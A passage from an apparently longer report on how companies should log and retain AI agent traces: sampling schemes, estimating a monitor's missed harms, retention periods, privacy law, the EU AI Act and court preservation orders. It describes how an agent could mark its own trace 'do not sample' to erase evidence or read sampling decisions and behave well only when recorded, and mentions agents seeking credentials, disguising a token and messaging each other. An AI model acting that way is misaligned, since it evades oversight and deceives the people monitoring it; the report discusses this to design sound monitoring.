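Larger groups also make estimates less precise. If the company keeps 30,000 sessions in groups of 10, and harmful sessions tend to occur in the same groups because one customer's bad instructions affect ten agents, the estimate is little more precise than one from 3,000 independent sessions. Analysts therefore have to calculate the margin of error from the number of groups, not the number of sessions.

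Random sampling does little to help an investigator trace unexpected links, because that requires every recent session, including those that seemed unrelated to the incident.

### A combined scheme for the example

Each method above keeps something the others lose, so a company that can't keep everything should combine them. For the example company, a reasonable scheme has four parts:

| What the company keeps | Sessions a month | Space |
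|---|---|---|
| **Score and short metadata for every session** | 1,000,000 | About 1 GB |
| **Full traces of flagged sessions and near misses** | 2,000 and 18,000 | About 17 GB |
| **Full traces of a random sample of other unflagged sessions** | About 30,000 | About 25 GB |
| **A rolling store of every full trace** | All recent sessions | About 28 GB for each day it covers |

Leaving out the rolling store, the company keeps the full traces of 50,000 sessions, or 5% of the total. The system handles each session in five steps:

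1. When the session starts, software that the agent can't reach assigns it an identifier, a group and a random number.
2. While the agent works, the system writes the full trace to the rolling store.
3. When the session ends, the system adds a row to a permanent table. The row contains the monitor's score and version, the group, the model, the customer, the tools used and the chance of selection.
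4. If the score is 60 or more, the system copies the trace to long-term storage. If the score is lower, the system copies the trace with a chance of 1 in 33. It copies linked sessions together.
5. The system deletes the trace from the rolling store when it reaches the age limit, unless an investigator has asked to keep it.

#### What each part repairs

The random sample lets the company estimate how many harms the monitor misses. Its 30,000 sessions are about as many as the company needs to show that a good monitor catches at least 80% of harms. People could read only 3,000 of them a month, but a model other than the monitor could read them all for about $6,300, at $1 per million tokens.

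The near misses, together with the table of scores, let engineers decide whether to lower the threshold to 60.

Engineers test a new rule on the near misses and the random sample together, which is less precise than having every trace. The earlier rule about password files would flag 5,000 sessions that the current monitor passes. If they all score below 60, the random sample contains about 150 of them. If reviewers find five harms among those 150, the rule would catch about 165 more harms a month, with a range of roughly 55 to 380. The range with full-trace logging was about 80 to 250.

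Investigators can use the flagged traces and the rolling store to reconstruct incidents. If every step of an incident happened in one flagged session, that session's trace is enough. If the steps were spread across several sessions, investigators can look for the other sessions in the rolling store, including those the monitor scored close to zero. The metadata table helps them find sessions that used the same tool or came from the same customer.

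Suppose engineers learn of a new kind of harm that affected 300 low-scoring sessions over the past year. The random sample would contain about nine of them, enough to estimate that there were a few hundred and perhaps to see roughly when they started. But without full-trace logging, the company still couldn't identify most of the other 291 or warn the customers involved.

#### When the scheme is worth the trouble

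For text alone, the scheme saves less than $16 a month at Google's rate, so a company that cares only about cost should keep everything.

The savings are larger for screen recordings. In a hosted service, keeping only 5% of a million hour-long recordings would cut the monthly bill from about $210,000 to about $10,500. The rolling store would add about $7,000 for each day of recordings it held, so the company would probably want to use cheaper storage for it. The scheme also suits a company that has agreed to delete most of its customers' data quickly, whatever the storage costs.

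### How the scheme can fail

#### The company doesn't record the chance of selection

Suppose reviewers go through the 50,000 stored traces and find 400 harms among the flagged sessions, 180 among the near misses and nine in the random sample. Each of those nine stands for 33 sessions, so they represent about 297 missed harms. Adding the 180 from the near misses gives 477 missed harms, so the monitor's recall is 400/877, or about 46%.

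If the system had put all the kept traces in one folder without recording each one's chance of selection, an analyst might count 589 harms, 400 of them caught by the monitor, and calculate a recall of 68%, much higher than the true figure. Multiplying every count by 20, because the folder holds 5% of all sessions, would leave recall at 68% and raise the estimated number of harms to almost 12,000.

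The company might be able to correct the mistake using its table of how many sessions fell in each score range. But this works only if the sampling rate stayed the same all month and nobody added traces for other reasons. If an engineer raised the rate for one customer, or saved 50 sessions after a complaint, the analyst would have to know which traces were kept as a result.

#### The rolling store is too short

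The rolling store has to keep sessions for longer than it takes people to notice a problem and work out which ones to save. In the July incident, an agent asked the message board for Hugging Face credentials on July 9, and OpenAI's staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20. By then, a seven-day store would have gone back only to July 13. OpenAI would have had the flagged sessions from earlier in the attack but not the unflagged ones, which may have included the request that helped start it.

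As soon as the monitor flags a session, the system can automatically save the rest of its group. It can't do this for sessions that nobody has yet connected to the incident, so the store still has to keep sessions for as long as an investigation takes.

#### The monitor flags too much

A broken rule might flag half of all sessions. The flagged traces would then take up 420 GB a month instead of less than 2 GB, and could push out the random sample if all the parts share one disk.

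Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested this kind of failure by adding a faulty trigger that fired for half of all requests. Hindsight gives each type of trigger its own share of capacity, so it still saved nearly all the traces for two other triggers that fired for 0.1% and 1% of requests. When it had to drop some of the faulty trigger's traces, it ranked them using their identifiers so that every machine dropped the same ones. A company that runs agents should likewise reserve space for the random sample. If space runs short, it should delete whole sessions at random and record the new chance of selection.

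#### The agent influences the choice

Tracing tools were designed for software that engineers trust. In one example from OpenTelemetry, the Collector drops any trace that carries a "do not sample" mark, even if the trace contains an error. This is useful for routine health checks, but an agent that could write to its own trace could add the mark to delete the evidence.

An agent could benefit just as much from reading the sampling information. Head samplers pass their decision along with the request, and OpenTelemetry can send the random number in the same way. An agent that found them might learn whether the system would keep its session, and behave well only in sessions that would be kept. The sampler should therefore run where agents can neither see nor change its decisions.

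## How long to keep traces, and the privacy and legal limits

The best argument for flag-only logging is privacy. Text costs little to store, but a trace can contain almost anything the agent read. An agent sent to fix a billing fault may open customer records, unreleased code and a file of passwords, and a log with full tool results will then contain copies of all three. The customers probably don't know that an agent read their records or that a copy was kept.

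### The privacy case for storing less

The example company runs a million sessions a month and flags 2,000. After a year, a thief who broke into a flag-only log would find 24,000 sessions, compared with 12 million in a full archive. If one session in a hundred shows a password, the full archive holds passwords from 120,000 sessions, though many of those passwords will have expired. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July searched for exposed credentials, which an archive like this would contain in large numbers.

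Governments and courts can also demand stored traces, and a company can't hand over what it never kept. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and another 620 that didn't seek content. Those numbers are small for a service of its size, but a lawsuit can affect far more people. In the copyright suits over ChatGPT, judges ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats.

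A record of what an agent did can also show when the employee using it started work, what they didn't understand and how often they asked for help. A manager could use these records to rank staff, even if the company kept them to catch misbehaving agents. Employees who suspect this may move their work to a private account, where the company can't monitor it.

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of collecting it, a principle called *data minimization*. The article also limits how long a company may keep data that identifies people. The company has a specific reason to suspect only the 2,000 sessions the monitor flagged, so it will struggle to justify keeping the other 998,000 indefinitely just in case.

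The strength of this argument depends on why the company keeps traces. If it only wants to act on what its monitor catches, the flags are enough. If it also wants to know what the monitor misses, it needs more than the flags, and a random sample of 30,000 sessions could be adequate. Only reconstructing incidents requires every session, and only until the incident comes to light. Minimization therefore fits storing all sessions temporarily and a small sample long term better than it fits keeping only the flags or keeping every session indefinitely.

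Flag-only logging also creates a privacy problem. In the example, four out of five flagged sessions are false alarms, so each month the company would label 1,600 harmless sessions as suspicious and keep them long after the ordinary ones were gone.

### Contracts that promise zero data retention

Many business customers insist on zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor responses. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models and began keeping all their prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Anthropic made the change because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards.

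*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models under the retention requirement, and that companies including Microsoft restricted their internal use. Within three months, Anthropic was again offering zero retention to eligible customers while it built an alternative. Privacy affects sales, since some large customers would rather go without a better model than leave their traces with its maker.

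Zero-retention agreements also have exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even when a customer has such an agreement. OpenAI can switch a zero-retention customer to "Safety Retention" for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep only the content that its classifiers flag, and have people review only that content. In both cases, the provider's log contains only flagged content.

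These contracts bind the provider but don't stop the customer from keeping its own traces. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a guide on a company blog, distinguishes how long the provider keeps data from how long the customer keeps it in storage it controls. A company that buys zero retention and sets up no storage of its own may have no traces to use in an investigation.

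### What the main providers keep

The providers' policies from the second half of 2026, together with an Anthropic page from June, give these periods for business customers without special agreements:

| Service | Ordinary content | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's API, most models** | Not kept by default | Up to 2 years |
| **Anthropic's API, Claude Fable and Mythos** | 30 days | Up to 2 years |
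| **OpenAI's API** | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, or longer if needed to prevent harm |
| **Google Cloud, ordinary Google models** | Not logged for abuse monitoring | Prompts for up to 90 days |
| **Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models** | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| **AWS, most OpenAI models** | Not kept | Up to 30 days |
| **AWS, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1** | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |

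Anthropic's pages differ slightly on how long it keeps ordinary API content. The June version of *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says Anthropic will delete it within 30 days, while the newer documentation says it is not kept by default. The June page also says that Anthropic keeps the text of flagged chats for up to two years and the safety classifiers' scores for those chats for up to seven.

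Products built for agents often keep more than the basic API does. Anthropic stores the transcripts of its Managed Agents service until the customer deletes them. When Claude Code runs on employees' own machines, their company can retrieve the transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API for six years by default. Transcripts of cloud sessions have no default retention period. OpenAI keeps compliance logs for enterprise customers for 30 days, so customers who want them longer have to download them continuously.

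### When the ordinary traces expire first

Suppose the example company keeps ordinary sessions for 30 days and flagged ones for two years, as Anthropic does for its newest models. At any time, it has every session from the last month. From the 23 months before that, it has only the 46,000 flagged sessions out of 23 million, so its older records are a flag-only log.

The company may not notice, because the archive still contains plenty of old text. But reviewers who sample the archive in December can estimate how many harms the monitor missed in November, not in March. Engineers can test a new rule only on the past month's traces.

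Comparisons over time can also be badly misleading. About 20% of the old sessions in the archive are harmful, because the monitor selected which sessions to keep. In the latest month, the rate is about 0.14% if the monitor missed 998 harms. An analyst who didn't know about this selection might conclude that the agents used to be about 140 times as dangerous.

The company can avoid this by moving a random sample of unflagged sessions into long-term storage before it deletes the rest, and recording each session's chance of selection. Under one retention option for its Decisions API, OpenAI may similarly keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review. If that sample is random, OpenAI can use it to estimate what its classifiers miss.

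### Matching the period to the detection delay

A full store is useful only if people discover an incident before the system deletes the traces. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of incidents surface within 20 days of the harm and 95% within 120 days. A log-normal curve, which allows for a long tail of late discoveries, fits both numbers:

share that surfaces within *t* days = Φ(ln(*t*/20)/1.09)

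Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For *t* = 30, the formula gives 65%, so if the company kept traces for 30 days, it would have deleted the trace of the harm in 35% of cases before anyone started looking.

The real loss is larger, because the steps that led to the harm came earlier and investigators need time to work out which sessions to save. The last column of the table allows ten days for the first and five for the second:

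| Full traces kept for | Incidents that surface in time | Incidents whose earliest steps survive |
|---|---|---|
| **7 days** | 17% | 0% |
| **30 days** | 65% | 40% |
| **90 days** | 92% | 89% |
| **135 days** | 96% | 95% |
| **180 days** | 98% | 97% |
| **365 days** | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Extending the retention period from 30 days to 135 raises the share of incidents with a full record from 40% to 95%, but gives a thief 4.5 times as many sessions to steal. Extending it to a year adds less than five percentage points and makes the store 2.7 times as large. Based on these figures, the company should keep everything for four or five months. Storing the text would cost about $70 a month at Google's standard rate.

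Published figures for how long breaches take to detect vary widely. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the intrusions it investigated in 2024 went unnoticed for a median of 11 days, or 26 days when an outsider alerted the victim. IBM's 2025 study of breached organizations gives an average of 181 days to identify a breach. A few very late discoveries can raise an average far above a median, and the two companies studied different cases.

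Both figures are for breaches of computer systems in general, not for harms caused by companies' own agents. In the July attack, OpenAI took 11 days to make the connection to Hugging Face. But agents had been leaving each other messages since May, so a system that kept traces for only 30 days would have deleted the earliest ones.

The company should replace the illustrative figures with its own as it gains experience, but its records will tend to make delays look too short. If it deletes traces after 30 days, it may be unable to confirm an incident reported on day 50 and may leave that incident out of its statistics. With the curve above, the median delay among incidents that surfaced within 30 days would be about 12 days instead of 20, so the company might wrongly conclude that keeping traces for 30 days is long enough.

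### The 2023 theft of US officials' email

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China broke into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user's identity. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

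The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June, about a month after the first known access. Its security team had written a rule that looked for unusual patterns in MailItemsAccessed, a log that records when someone opens items in a mailbox. Microsoft included that log only in a more expensive license, which the department had, so victims with the cheaper license couldn't have used the same rule.

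MailItemsAccessed was useful because it recorded ordinary access too. The forged tokens passed Microsoft's checks, so a log that stored only failed or suspicious logins would probably have shown nothing.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel for examining major incidents, recommended in its 2024 report that cloud companies agree on a minimum standard of audit logging and provide it at no extra charge. By then Microsoft had promised MailItemsAccessed to more customers and doubled the default retention of its standard audit logs from 90 days to 180.

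Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft suggested in September 2023 that they had found it in data from a 2021 system crash, but said that because of its retention policies it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft. It later acknowledged that it had found no crash data containing the key. The board concluded that Microsoft didn't know how or when the group had obtained it.

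A 180-day log would have covered the email theft, but not a key theft two years earlier. Records of who used or copied a signing key take up little space and contain little private material, so a company can keep them for years. The key theft doesn't justify keeping every agent trace that long, and the company can delete ordinary traces after a few months.

### What the law requires

#### The EU AI Act

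The AI Act's logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing, or as safety parts of products. Most coding agents don't count as high-risk. But if an employer used agent traces to evaluate its staff, its monitoring software might, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help identify risks and let the provider monitor the system after sale. The article doesn't require full traces, but logging only flagged actions would probably not be enough, since a provider can't judge how a system performs from suspicious cases alone. A short record of every session, plus full traces of the flagged ones, is more likely to comply.

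For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 12 sets a minimum that is close to flag-only logging. The log must record when each use starts and ends, but it must include the input data only where the search found a match. This avoids storing the face of everyone who passes a camera, but an investigator can't use the required log to find people the system should have matched and didn't.

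*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even detailed technical logs fall short of Article 12. According to the paper, many serious failures come from how people and AI systems divide the work, for example when nobody is sure who should check a result. Logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls may not show this. The argument is plausible, but it is one reading of duties that don't apply yet.

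Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both articles allow exceptions under other laws, particularly data protection law.

Articles 19 and 26 apply to whatever logs the system generates. If a high-risk system logs every session, its operator can't normally delete the logs of unflagged sessions after 30 days. If the system generates only flags, keeping them for six months would satisfy both articles, but the system would still have to comply with Article 12. Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

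These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the date that applies to them will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly.

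#### US federal agencies

In 2021, the White House budget office told federal agencies in memorandum M-21-31 to keep most security logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) rescinded that memorandum on May 22, 2026, partly because keeping vast amounts of data "without clear utility" had proved impractical and too expensive for most agencies. This gives some support for storing less.

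The new memorandum, M-26-14, still requires agencies to log far more than flags. They must keep their logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The logs have to show which identity performed an operation, which items it opened, changed or destroyed, and how much data an incident affected. Suspicious activity that security tools detect is only one of the 11 activities on the memorandum's list. An agency that stored only flags would not comply, but it might if it recorded its agents' actions without their prompts and reasoning.

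The memorandum isn't entirely consistent. A system can reach the "Advanced" level on its logging maturity scale with logs that are searchable for only three months, but the memorandum sets a six-month minimum elsewhere.

In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026), Nick Leiserson, a former White House cybersecurity official, objected that the old rules for agencies ended at once while the new technical guidance was at least 90 days away. The memorandum excludes military, intelligence and other national security systems, and it binds private companies only where they run systems for an agency.

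#### The ChatGPT copyright suits

A court can override a company's retention policy. On May 13, 2025, in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI argued in its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and forced it to break its promise to let users control how long it kept their chats.

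The ongoing duty ended on September 26, 2025, but the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside. OpenAI had told API customers with zero data retention that the order didn't affect them, because it had stored none of their data to preserve.

The next dispute was over which logs the publishers could see. OpenAI offered to search a sample of chats and hand over only those that appeared to involve the publishers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the magistrate judge's rejection of this plan and required OpenAI to hand over all 20 million chats in the sample. According to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, he agreed that chats without copied articles "may still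 be relevant to OpenAI’s fair use defense."

With only the search hits, the publishers would have been in the same position as a company that logs only flagged actions. The court also protected users' privacy by using a sample instead of the full archive of tens of billions of chats, and OpenAI removed identifying details. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* reported an order for another 88 million logs, from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied text.

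These orders don't create a general duty to log. But logging only what a monitor flags wouldn't have satisfied the May 2025 order, which covered all output data that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted.

### Compromises between keeping and deleting

#### Removing secrets before storage

Software can search each trace for passwords, names and card numbers and replace them before storing the log. If it replaces each password with a keyed hash, a code computed with a secret key, investigators can still see that two agents used the same password. The key matters even more for names and phone numbers, because without it anyone could hash a list of likely names or numbers and look for matches. Under the GDPR, hashed data that somebody can still link back to a person usually remains personal data.

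The software will miss some secrets. If 10,000 sessions a month contain a password and it removes the password from 99% of them, 100 are still stored with a readable password. The software is most likely to miss secrets that an agent has disguised, as OpenAI's model did when it split a token in two.

Redaction can remove what a reviewer needs. Suppose an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person. If the trace shows only that it sent "[removed]" to "[removed]", nobody can tell whether this was a leak or a routine message. Removing passwords does little harm to an investigation, because the text of a password seldom matters, but removing all names and file contents can make it impossible to judge whether a session was harmful.

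#### Sealing the traces until an incident

A company can encrypt full traces and let people open them only after an incident, with a second person's approval and a record of each access. Anthropic uses similar controls for conversations with its most capable models, which it stores for 30 days. By default, none of its staff can read these conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can gain access, and they can't alter the log of what they opened.

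Sealing traces protects employees from curious managers without destroying evidence. It doesn't help with incidents that nobody suspects, and if reviewers can open a trace only when it has been flagged, they can't estimate how many harms the monitor missed. The access rules should therefore also let reviewers open a fixed number of randomly chosen sessions each month. Sealing also doesn't protect against a court order if the company holds the key.

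The keys can instead stay with the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced such a system in September 2026. Customers can keep traces in their own cloud account. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of these traces for serious misuse, and any flags go to the customer's staff. OpenAI previewed a similar system in August, and its customers can choose to share flagged content with OpenAI, for example to appeal a decision.

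With these systems, the provider can't check on its own whether its flags were right. If an attacker uses credentials stolen from several customers, an investigator needs each customer to open its store. Customers also have to keep their traces long enough, because the automated scan can't recover deleted traces.

#### Keeping everything briefly, then a sample

The company could keep every trace for 135 days and after that only the flagged sessions, the near misses and one in 33 of the rest. This preserves most of what the company needs to measure the monitor and reconstruct incidents, and deletes about 95% of the private material within five months. It is probably the best choice for most companies if they also remove passwords from the traces and seal them.

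It works badly for incidents that surface late. If the explanation is in one unflagged, low-scoring session, that session has a 3% chance of surviving. If it is spread across several such sessions, they will almost never all survive. The company also usually can't tell which customers an old kind of harm affected.

#### Keeping scores or hashes without the text

A table of scores shows how many sessions the monitor flagged each month and how the scores shifted over time. It doesn't show whether a flag was correct, and engineers can't run a new monitor on the scores alone. If the score distribution changes after an update, nobody can tell from the table whether the agents or the monitor changed.

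Darinor suggests hashing everything the model received and, if storage is tight, keeping full copies only of what is hardest to recover later, such as retrieved documents and the agent's memory. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a copy from another source is genuine, but can't use it to recover the text if nobody kept a copy.

Scores can also harm the people they describe. Under Anthropic's policy, the company can keep a flagged chat's score for five years after deleting its text. If the flag was a false alarm, the company still has a score marking the chat as suspicious, but no longer has the conversation that would have shown the mistake.
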